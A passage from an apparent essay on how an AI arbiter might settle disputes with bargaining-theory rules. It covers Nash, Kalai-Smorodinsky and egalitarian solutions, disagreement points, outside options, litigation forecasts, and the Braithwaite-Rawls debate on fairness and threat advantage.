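If the firms can't share the machine, the only certain outcomes are (120, 0) and (0, 40). Nash's rule then recommends a coin flip. If A gets the machine with probability *q*, the product of expected gains is 120*q* × 40(1 − *q*), which is largest at *q* = ½. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also recommends a coin flip. The egalitarian rule gives A the machine with probability ¼, so both firms expect 30 points.

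Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects that no rational arbiter could strictly prefer the coin flip. On the standard theory of rational choice under risk, which Nash himself applies to the parties, the value of a coin flip is the average of the values of its two outcomes:

$$\tfrac12 u(\text{A gets it})+\tfrac12 u(\text{B gets it})$$

An average can't exceed both numbers that go into it, so if the arbiter ranks the coin flip above both giving the machine to A and giving it to B, its preferences violate the theory.

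Peitler's alternative, relative utilitarianism, sets each party's no-deal utility to 0 and its best possible utility to 1, then maximises the sum. For the indivisible machine, both outcomes score 1, so the arbiter is indifferent and may toss a coin. If the firms can divide the hours, the sum is *x*/120 + *y*/40, which is largest at (40, 40). By accepting this argument, A would lose a third of the 60 hours it gets under Nash's rule.

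The standard reply is that a coin flip is fair because it gives both parties a chance. Peitler gives three answers. First, if people value having had a chance, the theory can count that as a benefit of a public coin flip. The test is therefore a secret coin flip, which seems to have little appeal. Second, flipping a coin is a natural way to break ties, which requires no strict preference. Third, a coin protects the parties from a biased arbiter, but Peitler's theory assumes an unbiased one.

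The first two answers are good. The third is less convincing for an AI arbiter, because a party usually can't check whether the system is biased, and a public lottery would limit the damage if it were. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association's figure that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases, as a sign that fairness doesn't require equal outcomes. But those arbitrators decide who is right under a contract or the law, whereas neither firm here has a better claim to the machine.

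The objection matters most when the parties are bargaining over something they can't split, such as a family home. With hours or money, the arbiter can use the rules to find a compromise without a lottery, so it never has to prefer a gamble to both of the gamble's outcomes.

### Mediation without known utilities

All these rules assume that the arbiter has numbers for how much each party values each settlement. People often know which of two settlements they prefer but can't say by how much. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) studies a mediator who knows only the direction in which each party would most like to change the current proposal. The mediator can estimate this direction by suggesting small changes and asking each party whether it likes them.

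They prove that no method using only these directions can find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in every problem. In their example, the parties choose a number *x* between 0 and 1. The first party wants 0 and has a cost of *x*², the second wants 1 and has a cost of (*x* − 1)², and failing to agree costs each of them 1. Both rules choose ½. If the first party's cost is changed to *x*⁴, that party still wants to move towards 0 from every point, so the mediator sees the same directions, but Nash's rule now chooses about 0.60 and Kalai-Smorodinsky about 0.62. Scale invariance doesn't help, because it covers only changes to the scale's zero point and unit, and going from *x*² to *x*⁴ stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

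Gupta and colleagues propose a different solution, the Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS). The mediator starts with any proposal and repeatedly moves it in all the parties' preferred directions at once. Each party's pull is proportional to the distance between the current proposal and that party's favourite outcome. In the example, the pulls are *x* towards 0 and 1 − *x* towards 1, so they balance at ½ with either cost function. If the pulls were not weighted by distance, they would always cancel and the proposal would never move.

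The method removes the need to measure how much people care, but it also leaves out the disagreement point, so a party that would do well without a deal gets no credit for it. The result depends on favourite outcomes and distances, which can also be contested. In the machine dispute, A's favourite outcome is 120 hours for A. B is equally happy with any outcome that gives A 40 hours or fewer, since B can then finish all its jobs. If the mediator takes 40 as B's favourite, the method gives A 80 hours, and if the mediator takes zero, it gives A 60. The example is too simple to meet all the assumptions of the paper's proofs, but the formula works in the same way. When an agreement covers several issues, the units used to measure distance can also matter, so counting delivery time in weeks instead of days may change who gets what.

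## The disagreement point and how it is estimated

In the dispute between the two firms, the disagreement point was an idle machine, worth nothing to either. Suppose instead that A owns an old machine that would earn it 20 points, but has staff for only one machine at a time. Nash's rule now maximises (*x* − 20)*y*, and the result moves from (60, 30) to (70, 25). A gets ten extra hours because it owns the old machine, even though it will never use it.

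Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe how the disagreement point excludes any agreement that leaves a party worse off than no deal would, and how it favours the party that stands to gain less from agreeing. An AI arbiter has to decide what "no deal" means before it can estimate this point.

### What "no deal" can mean

The jersey dispute shows how many answers there are. The table shows Nash's rule applied to the same seven agreements and preferences, with only the assumed no-deal outcome changing.

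| Assumed no-deal outcome | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Refund | Reviews left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo: no refund, both reviews up | 14 | 55 | Half | Seller's |
| Outside option: the buyer's bank reverses the payment | 71 | 16 | Full | None |
| Predicted court result: even chance of a full refund or none | 42.5 | 35.5 | Full | Seller's |
| Worst for each party on the Pareto frontier | 13 | 15 | Full | Seller's |
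| Random dictator: a coin decides who picks the agreement | 56.5 | 57.5 | Full | Seller's |
| Status quo without the seller's review | 30 | 39 | Full | Seller's |
| Status quo without either review | 16 | 69 | Half | Seller's |

The last two rows remove possible misconduct from the status quo. If the arbiter counts only the seller's review as misconduct, the buyer gets the whole price back. If it counts both reviews, the buyer gets half, because removing the buyer's review is worth 30 points to the seller. To set a baseline that ignores misconduct, the arbiter therefore has to decide who misbehaved, which may be what the parties were arguing about in the first place.

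The arbiter can read each party's worst outcome off the feasible set without predicting anything, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that this outcome can depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose the two firms could also sign a contract that would lose A 20 points and gain B nothing. If the arbiter takes the worst outcome among all possible agreements, the disagreement point falls from (0, 0) to (−20, 0), and Nash's rule cuts A's share from 60 hours to 50. The arbiter can avoid this problem by looking only at the Pareto frontier, where A's worst outcome is 40 and B's is 0. Nash's rule then gives (80, 20).

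A random dictator is a party chosen by lot to pick any agreement it likes. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau 2008) gives each of two parties an even chance of being chosen, but forbids the chosen party from withholding a benefit it could give the other at no loss to itself. In the machine dispute, A would pick (120, 0) and B would pick (40, 40). The average is (80, 20), which is on the frontier, so nothing remains to bargain over. Without the restriction, B might do its 40 jobs and leave the other 40 hours unused. The average would then be (60, 20), and Nash's rule would give (70, 25), which is five more jobs for B than it gets with the restriction.

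None of these baselines includes actions a party might take purely to put pressure on the other. Nash added such actions in 1953. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that each party in his model first commits itself to an action it will take if talks fail. The two actions fix the threat point, and the parties then bargain from it. Each party chooses its threat for its effect on the settlement, so it may choose one that would hurt itself, as long as it would hurt the other party more.

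Using a threat point as the disagreement point can reward extortion. Suppose B has stock worth £100,000, and A could spend £10,000 to destroy it. If A has no reason to do so, the status quo is £0 for A and £100,000 for B, and there is nothing to negotiate. But if A commits to the threat, the threat point is −£10,000 for A and £0 for B. The surplus is then £110,000, and splitting it equally means B pays A £45,000 to leave the stock alone. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows more generally that bargaining from Nash's threat point can leave a party worse off than if everyone had pursued their own interests without bargaining.

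Binmore and colleagues stress that the threats in Nash's model have to be binding commitments, which few real threats are. Once talks have failed, A gains nothing by spending £10,000 to ruin someone else's stock, so B has little reason to believe that A would do it. An arbiter that considers only what would happen without a deal therefore leaves out most threats of this kind, but still counts those that a party would want to carry out.

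### Outside options and stalled talks

A party's outside option can be the wrong disagreement point, even though it seems the natural choice. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows why by connecting Nash's rule to a model in which the parties take turns making offers. They want to agree either because delay makes an agreement worth less to them or because the talks might break down. As either pressure becomes very small, the result approaches Nash's solution, but the appropriate disagreement point depends on which pressure the parties face.

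Suppose A and B are dividing £100, and each round of delay makes any agreement worth 10% less to both. The party making the first offer keeps about £52.60 and offers £47.40. The other accepts, because refusing would mean getting £52.60 one round later, which is worth only £47.40 now. As the rounds get shorter and each delay costs less, the split approaches £50 each.

Now suppose A could leave and get £30 elsewhere. B can ignore any threat to leave, since A does better by staying, so the split is still about equal. If A could get £60 elsewhere, the threat would be believable, and B would have to offer £60, but no more, to keep A from leaving.

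An arbiter that used these options as disagreement points would instead give A £65 in the first case (£30 plus half of the remaining £70) and £80 in the second. The outside option should only set a minimum, which has no effect unless A would otherwise get less.

What belongs in the disagreement point is what the parties receive while talks drag on without a deal, or what they would receive if some outside event ended the talks. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's survey gives a formula that combines the two. If party *i* gets nothing while talks continue and *b<sub>i</sub>* if they break down, its disagreement utility is

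$$q_i=\frac{\lambda b_i}{\lambda+\rho_i}$$

where λ is the rate at which talks break down and ρ<sub>i</sub> is the rate at which the party discounts the future. With a breakdown payoff of 30 and both rates at 2% a month, *q<sub>i</sub>* is 15. The party's weight in Nash's product is proportional to 1/(λ + ρ<sub>i</sub>), so an opponent who discounts the future at 6% a month gets only half as much weight. If the risk of breakdown matters far more than impatience, the weights become nearly equal and the disagreement point approaches the breakdown payoffs, as in Nash's original theory.

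It therefore matters whether A can run its old machine during the negotiations. If so, A gets 20 while talks stall, and Nash's rule gives (70, 25). If A can use the machine only by leaving the negotiations for good, the 20 is an outside option, and the result stays at (60, 30) because that already gives A more than 20. An AI arbiter that finds "20 points without a deal" in A's accounts can't tell from the number alone which case applies.

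The survey also warns that the result depends on details such as when a party can leave. The result assumes that a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. If a party can instead leave right after the other refuses, as in deals made quickly by telephone, a "final offer" may or may not be believable, and the theory no longer predicts a single outcome. Nobody actually negotiates in a simulated bargain, so the arbiter has to choose which kind of negotiation to simulate.

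Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested both approaches in *An outside option experiment*. The prediction that outside options don't matter unless a party would actually leave did well compared with the conventional method of using them as disagreement points. Navarro and Veszteg's experiment with the virtual hens supports the same conclusion, since the best predictor was an equal split with each side's no-deal payoff as a minimum.

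People may also give their no-deal payoffs less weight than the theory does. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), participants earned their no-deal payoffs rather than being assigned them. About a quarter of the time, one side's no-deal payoff was more than half of the sum being divided, so that side would do worse with an equal split than with no deal. Participants still responded less to their bargaining positions than theory predicts. An arbiter that gives a party half a point for every extra no-deal point is probably giving these payoffs more weight than the parties would have.

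### A lawsuit over 100

When the alternative to settling is a trial, the disagreement point is mostly a forecast. Suppose a claimant sues for 100 and wins either the full amount or nothing. The claimant's chance of winning is *p*, and each side pays its own legal costs, *c<sub>C</sub>* for the claimant and *c<sub>D</sub>* for the defendant. Both care only about the average amount of money they would end up with.

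Without a settlement, the claimant expects to receive 100*p* − *c<sub>C</sub>*, and the defendant expects to pay 100*p* + *c<sub>D</sub>*. Settling saves both sets of costs, and all three of the main rules divide this saving equally. The settlement is therefore halfway between the two amounts:

$$S=100p+\frac{c_D-c_C}{2}$$

If the claimant has a 60% chance of winning and each side's costs are 10, the claimant expects to receive 50 from a trial and the defendant expects to pay 70, so the settlement is 60. If the arbiter estimates the chance at 50% instead, the settlement is 50. The ten-point error lowers the settlement by the full 10 because the estimate affects both no-deal amounts, making a trial look worse for the claimant and better for the defendant.

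Legal costs affect the award even though nobody goes to court. If the claimant's costs are 20 instead of 10 and the chance of winning is still 60%, the settlement falls to 55. A claimant who needs an interpreter or lives far from the court therefore gets less for an equally strong claim. Similarly, a well-funded defendant with cheap in-house lawyers pays less.

The direction of this effect depends on who pays the costs. If the loser pays both sides' costs, as is common in England, the claimant expects to receive 52, which is 60 minus a 40% chance of paying 20. The defendant expects to pay 72, so the settlement is 62. Raising the claimant's costs to 20 now raises the settlement to 63, because the defendant will probably have to pay them. An arbiter that assumes the wrong costs rule would adjust the award in the wrong direction.

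The formula also assumes that the claimant would sue if there were no deal. If the claimant's costs were 70 and each side paid its own, a trial would leave the claimant with −10 on average, so the claimant would have no reason to sue. The no-deal outcome would then be that the defendant pays nothing. The formula still gives a settlement of 30, which the defendant would be paying to avoid a lawsuit that the claimant would not want to bring.

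Parties also tend to disagree about their chances. Suppose that in a dispute over 100, the claimant believes the chance of winning is 70% and the defendant believes it is 50%. With costs of 10 each, the claimant won't accept less than 60 and the defendant won't pay more than 60. If either were slightly more optimistic, they would not settle. An arbiter that used the parties' beliefs would sometimes have to report that no bargain exists. If it replaces both beliefs with its own forecast, it always finds a settlement, but the parties, with the beliefs they had, might not have accepted it.

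### What an error costs under each rule

An error has the same effect under the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules in a dispute over money, but not in the machine dispute. The table shows what happens in the machine dispute if the arbiter wrongly credits one firm with 20 hours of work elsewhere, which is worth 20 points to A or 10 to B.

| Rule | Nobody has other work | A credited with 20 points | B credited with 10 points |
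|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (60, 30) | (70, 25) | (50, 35) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (72, 24) | (75.6, 22.2) | (62.5, 28.75) |
| Egalitarian | (40, 40) | (53.3, 33.3) | (30, 40) |

Nash's rule moves 10 hours from one firm to the other in both cases. The egalitarian rule is more sensitive to the error about A and moves 13.3 hours, because it first gives A all the points A would have without a deal and divides only the rest. With the error about B, A again loses 10 hours, but B has no more jobs to do with them, so the machine stands idle and the error hurts A without helping B.

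Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the error about A moves just 3.6 hours, but the error about B moves 9.5, almost as many as under Nash's rule, so the error about A alone doesn't show that the rule is the safest. The two errors have different effects because the ideal point depends on the disagreement point. Crediting A with 20 points doesn't reduce the most B could get, because B has only 40 jobs and there is still time for all of them. Crediting B with 10 points raises B's starting point and also shrinks A's claim, by cutting the most A could get from 120 to 100.

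Which rule is most robust to bad estimates therefore depends on whose no-deal outcome is hard to estimate. If A keeps careful accounts but B's alternatives are highly uncertain, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule protects A hardly more than Nash's does.

With the same figures, A gains 10 hours under Nash's rule and 13.3 under the egalitarian rule if it persuades the arbiter that it has 20 points of other work when it has none. B can't test the claim by letting the talks stall, so the arbiter has to detect the exaggeration from the evidence.

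### Uncertain outcomes and predicted judgments

An arbiter could wait until the no-deal outcome is known, or settle the dispute now using the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose A's no-deal utility will turn out to be either 0 or 40, with equal probability. Under Nash's rule, waiting leads to (60, 30) or (80, 20), which average (70, 25). Settling now with an estimate of 20 also gives (70, 25). Under the egalitarian rule, waiting and settling now also give the same expected result.

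Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, waiting leads to (72, 24) or (80, 20), an average of (76, 22), whereas settling now gives about (75.6, 22.2). A would therefore prefer to wait and B to settle now. The difference is small here, but it means the parties can disagree about when to make the award even if they accept both the rule and the estimate.

Some theorists rule out such conflicts with an axiom requiring that everyone do at least as well by settling now on the basis of expected payoffs as by waiting. Chun and Thomson (1990), in *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points*, used axioms about this kind of uncertainty to support Nash's rule. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, showed that several such axioms lead to a family of rules that includes both the Nash and egalitarian solutions, so accounting for uncertainty narrows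 the choice of rule but doesn't settle it.

This theory takes the probabilities as given. In the lawsuit, the arbiter has to estimate *p*, and past judgments are the obvious source. The model in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) correctly predicted about 70% of the court's outcomes over nearly two centuries, using only information available before each decision. Many higher accuracy figures come from an easier task. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) surveyed more than 150 papers and found that only about 7% really predicted court decisions. The others mostly used text written after the court had decided, such as the judgment's own summary of the facts.

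Today's AI systems are much more capable than the ones in those studies, but the formula needs a probability for the particular case, and better accuracy at predicting the winner would not by itself provide one. Such probabilities are usually tested for calibration, which means that claimants should win about 60% of the cases in which the system gives them a 60% chance. But two well-calibrated systems can disagree about the same case. If half of all claims succeed, a system that gives every claim a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated. A system that assigns 80% to strong claims and 20% to weak ones can also be perfectly calibrated. With costs of 10 each, a claimant with a strong case would get 50 under the first system and 80 under the second.

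The claimant in that example has a good argument that the arbiter should have used the more informative system, but can't show that the 50% forecast was false, because a single trial would end in a win or a loss and either is consistent with a 50% chance. The data are also a problem, because courts decide only the disputes that the parties failed to settle, and these may differ from the ones that reach the arbiter. Errors also affect the parties unequally. An insurer with thousands of claims can expect mistakes in both directions to roughly cancel out, but an injured person usually has only one claim.

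### Whether bargaining power should count

Suppose the arbiter's forecast is perfect. It may still be unfair to base the award on it. The classic dispute about this began with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955) proposed a settlement between two musicians. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet. They live next door to each other, the walls are thin, and both can practise only during the same hour each evening. Braithwaite gave them these utilities, with Luke's first:

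| | Matthew plays | Matthew is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays | 1, 2 | 7, 3 |
| Luke is silent | 4, 10 | 2, 1 |

Matthew and Luke each most want to play alone. Matthew would rather they both play than neither, and Luke has the opposite preference. The threat of both playing at once is therefore more useful to Matthew than to Luke. Braithwaite converted their utilities to a common scale of his own and gave the two men equal gains over the outcome in which both play. As a result, Matthew gets 26 of every 43 evenings and Luke gets 17.

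Other baselines give very different results with the same numbers. If we apply Nash's rule and let both men choose their best threats, both threaten to play, and Luke gets one evening in 14. If the baseline is silence, he gets about 31% of the evenings. Silence favours Matthew, although it looks neutral, because Luke loses more from it relative to what he could win. If the baseline is each man's worst outcome on the frontier, which is listening to the other every night, they get half the evenings each.

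John Rawls rejected Braithwaite's approach in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that division according to threat advantage is not a conception of justice, because such a conception has to rest on features of people and their situation that don't depend on their power to intimidate. He also changed the example so that Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Rawls said that, on Braithwaite's analysis, it would then be fair for Matthew to play as often as he likes. In Rawls's view, the analysis lacked a morally acceptable status quo, which bargaining theory could not supply.

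The usual reply is that an arbiter who ignores bargaining power will propose terms that the stronger party refuses. Binmore (1988) takes a related position in *Social Contract II*. He wants a theory of the social contract that could persuade a sceptical conservative, so he avoids assumptions that such a person is bound to reject and treats the parties as motivated only by rational self-interest.

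This reply shows only that no party should get less than it could get without a deal. It doesn't show that the arbiter should measure gains from that point and divide them equally. The same distinction came up with outside options. If Matthew gets half of the evenings, his utility averages 6.5, compared with 2 if both men play every night. He might refuse in the hope of a better offer, but he would lose by refusing for good. Using bargaining power only to set a minimum would answer the practical objection and remove most of what Rawls objected to, though not all of it, since a threat can raise the minimum too.

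It also matters whether the stronger party can refuse to take part. In a voluntary scheme, Matthew can decline if he expects a bad award, so the arbiter has a practical reason to respect his minimum. If the arbiter can impose a settlement without his consent, there has to be some other justification for giving him anything because of his ability to make noise.

Binmore doesn't offer such an argument, because he denies that Nash's solution has any merit as an ethical concept. He thinks it is a mistake to read it as a scheme for fair arbitration, and that ethical decisions need comparisons between people's utilities, which Nash's axioms exclude. He treats the solution as a prediction of what self-interested people would agree to under ideal conditions, to be judged only by its accuracy. In their survey, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein similarly treat the theory as only peripherally relevant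 to how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute.

The disagreement point an AI arbiter should use depends on whether its award is presented as a prediction of the parties' agreement or as a fair outcome. A prediction requires the real no-deal outcome, including the noise and the unequal legal costs. For a fair award, accuracy is not enough, and the baseline also needs a moral justification. A party could reasonably ask which of the two claims the award is based on.

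### When there is no fact about disagreement

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a more basic problem when they model a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as parties bargaining over what the person should do, and give a theory more weight in Nash's product the more confident the person is in it. But moral theories don't negotiate, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that one has to choose a disagreement point that makes the resulting theory satisfactory, and they find no uniquely compelling choice.

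The choice of disagreement point can override the weights given to the theories. Suppose one theory has 99% of the weight, another has 1%, and they rank two options differently. If disagreement is exactly as bad for each theory as its less preferred option, the first theory's preferred option is chosen 99% of the time. Now suppose that, for the first theory, disagreement is worse than its less preferred option by 200 times the difference in value between the two options, while the second theory's position is unchanged. Because the first theory now has so much more to lose from disagreement, Nash's rule picks the second theory's preferred option outright, by a condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive.

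Treutlein faces the same difficulty in the case of agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate, but might each do their part of a compromise because they expect similar agents to reason in the same way. They never bargain, so it is unclear what should count as the outcome without a compromise. He considers a baseline in which everyone pursues their own goals, and Nash's threat point. He also suggests choosing the disagreement point so that no subgroup would do better by leaving the compromise, which justifies the point by its consequences rather than as a prediction of what would happen without a compromise.

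For real parties, the disagreement point depends at least in part on facts, such as whether the buyer's bank reverses payments like this one and whether A's old machine works, and there is a court that would hear the lawsuit. An arbiter can be wrong about these things, and a party can bring evidence about them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objection therefore doesn't show that every disagreement point is equally acceptable in an ordinary dispute.

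The facts limit which "no deal" outcomes the arbiter can consider, but choosing among them requires a judgment about the purpose of the award. If the seller and buyer hadn't agreed by Friday, they might have agreed on Monday, gone to court or given up. What would have happened depends on how long the imagined talks last and what the parties may do in the meantime. The bank, the court and the status quo may all be real alternatives, and in the jersey dispute they lead to three different agreements.

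The problem is much worse if the parties have signed a contract that sends every dispute to the AI arbiter. If they fail to agree, the arbiter decides, so its own award is the real no-deal outcome of the bargain it is simulating. This makes the calculation circular. Suppose the firms expect the arbiter to choose (60, 30). With (60, 30) as the disagreement point, neither can gain without the other losing, so every rule that gives each firm at least its disagreement payoff returns (60, 30). If they expect (100, 10), or any other division on the frontier, the same reasoning returns that division.

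To avoid this circularity, the arbiter has to assume that the contract had no such clause and estimate what a court would have done or how the firms would have managed on their own. This may be a sensible approach, and evidence can help with the estimate, but the parties deliberately contracted out of that situation, perhaps because one of them could not afford to go to court.

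## Whether any bargaining solution can be called the right one

Suppose the two firms accept that an idle machine is the right no-deal outcome. The arbiter applies Nash's rule and gives them (60, 30). A complains that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would have given it 72 hours. B could make the same kind of complaint about that settlement, so A has shown only that it prefers a different rule. To show that the arbiter chose wrongly, A needs a standard that B also has reason to accept.

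The right bargaining solution might be the one whose axioms the parties accept, the one that predicts the agreement they would reach, or the one they consented to in advance. Several solutions might also be reasonable, in which case A can object only to an arbitrary or inconsistent choice.

The choice of rule can make a difference of more than 12 hours. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) measures each party's gain as a fraction of the most it could gain and calculates the largest possible difference between two rules. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules differ most in a problem that matches the machine dispute, but with 30 jobs for B instead of 40. There, Nash gives A 60 hours and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives A 80.

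A also has to decide whether it is objecting to the rule or to the outcome. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) separates the requirements on each. The egalitarian rule is inefficient in some disputes, but its settlement of (40, 40) is efficient here, so A can't object to the settlement on that ground. Monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives are even harder to use against an award, because they compare two disputes and no single award can violate them. To use them, A would have to show what the arbiter would have done if the facts had been different.

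### Axioms the parties accept

The argument for Nash's rule goes like this:

1. Anyone who accepts a set of axioms has to accept whatever follows from them.
2. Both firms accept Nash's axioms, or would accept them if they thought about it.
3. Only Nash's rule satisfies those axioms.
4. Therefore, both firms have to accept Nash's rule.

Nash proved the third premise, so the weak point is the claim that both firms accept the axioms. People can find each of several axioms appealing even though no rule satisfies them all. A might agree that removing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't change the outcome, and also that A shouldn't get fewer hours because B became more efficient. No efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule guarantees both.

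One reply is to replace the disputed axiom with a less controversial one. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, derives Nash's rule from scale invariance and the Suppes-Sen principle, a weak and widely accepted criterion of justice. Under this principle, one agreement beats another if it gives each party at least as much and one of them more, either directly or after the parties' gains are swapped. Suppose each of B's jobs counts for 2.5 points. The Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement then gives A 72 and B 60. Another feasible agreement gives A 62.4 and B 72, which beats it because swapping those gains gives A 72 and B 62.4. No feasible agreement can beat Nash's in this way, whatever the units. Swapping gains doesn't change their product, and changing a unit multiplies every product by the same number, so an agreement that beat Nash's would need a larger product, and Nash's already has the largest.

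This is elegant, but comparing A's 72 with B's 72 makes sense only if a point is worth the same to both. Mariotti's result depends on applying the principle in any units, and a party who rejects scale invariance has no reason to allow that. The test based on equal gains and equal losses singles out the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule instead, but only for two parties, as Rachmilevitch (2011) showed in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*. With three or more, no scale-invariant rule always passes the test.

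#### Judgments about grapefruit and avocados

Another reply is to test the axioms by their results. *On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) does this using Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which one writes down axioms, finds the rule they lead to, and revises the axioms if the rule's recommendations clash with people's moral judgments.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked young men and women how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith. In one version, the two care only about a vitamin. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's extracts 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. In another version, Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. Yaari and Bar-Hillel then lowered Smith's figures to 20 milligrams and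 $0.20. They put each question to a different group of 102 to 163 people. In every division in the table except the last, Smith gets all the avocados.

| Grapefruit for Jones | Vitamins, Smith at 50 | Vitamins, Smith at 20 | Tastes, Smith at 50 | Tastes, Smith at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (Nash) | 2% | 3% | 35% | 47% |
| 9 | 8% | Not an option | 24% | Not an option |
| 8 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | 82% | 7% | 28% | 28% |
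| 6 | 0% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| 4 | Not an option | 82% | Not an option | 6% |
| 6, and half the avocados | 8% | 4% | 9% | 12% |

If the disagreement point is no fruit for either man, Nash's rule gives Jones 12 grapefruit in all four cases and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives him 8. A preference for equal vitamins may explain why people's views at first seem to fit the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, since 8 grapefruit also gives both men 800 milligrams. When Smith's metabolism got worse, most people gave him more fruit to keep the vitamins equal, which scale invariance forbids. But when he extracted only 9.1 milligrams per fruit, just 38% of 52 respondents still equalised the vitamins.

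The comparison between vitamins and tastes is a more serious problem. The utilities are the same in both versions, so a rule that uses only utilities and a disagreement point has to treat them alike. The respondents treated them differently, compensating Smith for a bad metabolism but not for a weak liking for fruit. If they are right, none of the usual rules can be correct for every dispute, and a party could reasonably object that the arbiter never asked about the reasons for that party's preferences.

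These were hypothetical questions about strangers, though professional economists gave almost the same answers to the first one. It is also unclear what rule should replace the usual ones. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* reports that most people want to allocate by need and only a minority by beliefs, but that being more specific without being ad hoc is very hard. Real disputes also mix the categories, since a sculptor who says she requires expensive stone could be describing a need or a taste.

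### Predicting the agreement

If the award is legitimate because it gives the parties the agreement they would have reached, and one rule predicts that agreement best, the arbiter should use that rule. On this view, a party can use ordinary evidence to show that the arbiter made an error. For example, if the firms had shared the machine in three earlier years and split the hours equally each time, A would struggle to defend a claim to 72 hours.

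The experimental evidence mostly goes against the rules that theorists prefer. In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) had 30 pairs of male students bargain face to face, ten pairs in each of three conditions. The first ten pairs could share a dollar in any way they agreed on, and all of them split it equally.

In another condition, one student could not receive more than 60 cents. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives that student 37.5 cents and the partner 62.5, while the limit does not change the split under Nash's rule. In all ten pairs, each student again took 50 cents. In the last condition, the pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth two cents each to one student and one cent each to the other. Nash's rule gives each student 30 chips, worth 60 cents to one and 30 cents to the other. All ten pairs divided the chips 20 and 40, so both students earned 40 cents.

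Nydegger and Owen concluded that their experiment supported independence of irrelevant alternatives and contradicted scale invariance. The evidence for independence is weaker than it looks, because students who wanted to split the money equally would have ignored a limit set above an equal share, whether or not they accepted the axiom.

The virtual-hen experiment supported the same conclusion 46 years later. Navarro and Veszteg gave participants a simulator that showed what both sides would earn from any division, so they could easily find one with equal earnings. The results were similar in Paris and Tokyo, and in sessions with a plainer story. Many agreements violated a further axiom, midpoint domination, which requires each party to do at least as well as they would on average if a coin toss decided who got everything. Navarro and Veszteg suggest that economists often choose scale-invariant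 rules because they are convenient. Such rules give the same answer whether an economist writes a wage negotiation in terms of wages, hours or utility.

The main objection to using prediction as the standard is that the predicted solution depends on how the parties would have negotiated. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) analyses a negotiation in which the parties can revise their claims or make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The result is Nash's solution if they can make no revisions and Kalai-Smorodinsky if they can make every revision. Tatur's *On Bargaining Norms as Solutions to Cost–Minimization Problems* examines which norm a society could sustain most easily if people could break it at a cost. The answer is Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, an equal split of the money or something else, depending on the technological assumptions.

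A defender of prediction can reply that the arbiter should look at how negotiations in the parties' trade usually go. This is sensible where such a practice exists, but habits can change. In Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues' *Focal Points and Bargaining*, the experimenters conditioned different groups to use four different bargaining solutions and then let them play for a long time. The median participant eventually behaved as if maximising earnings, often to within a fraction of a penny. An arbiter that relies on a fairness norm therefore has to assess whether the norm would last once the parties could earn more by abandoning it.

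### Consent in advance

Suppose the contract between the firms names Nash's rule. The argument from consent requires that both firms agreed to this particular rule, and that free and informed agreement gives each a duty to the other to accept the result. The rule need not be fair or predict anything, so the firms could bind themselves to a coin flip in the same way.

Consent is often much less specific than this. If a contract sends disputes to "an AI system" without naming a rule, a firm that signs it hasn't chosen Nash over Kalai-Smorodinsky, and may not know of either. Even a firm that knows the rule may not foresee its effect. If A expected B to have 60 jobs, it would have expected (60, 30) under both rules, and so had no reason to argue about the choice when it signed. A loses 12 hours from the choice only because B turned out to have 40 jobs.

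One reply is that contracts always involve risks of this kind. Uncertainty can even make consent fairer, but only if both parties are equally ignorant. When neither firm knows whose work will be limited, neither can pick a rule to suit itself. A company that signs the same contract with hundreds of small customers, however, can work out which rule will usually favour it, and the customers can't.

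A's best argument against a claim of consent is often that the firms never agreed on a rule. The arbiter might then try to work out which rule they would have agreed on.

### Bargaining over the rule

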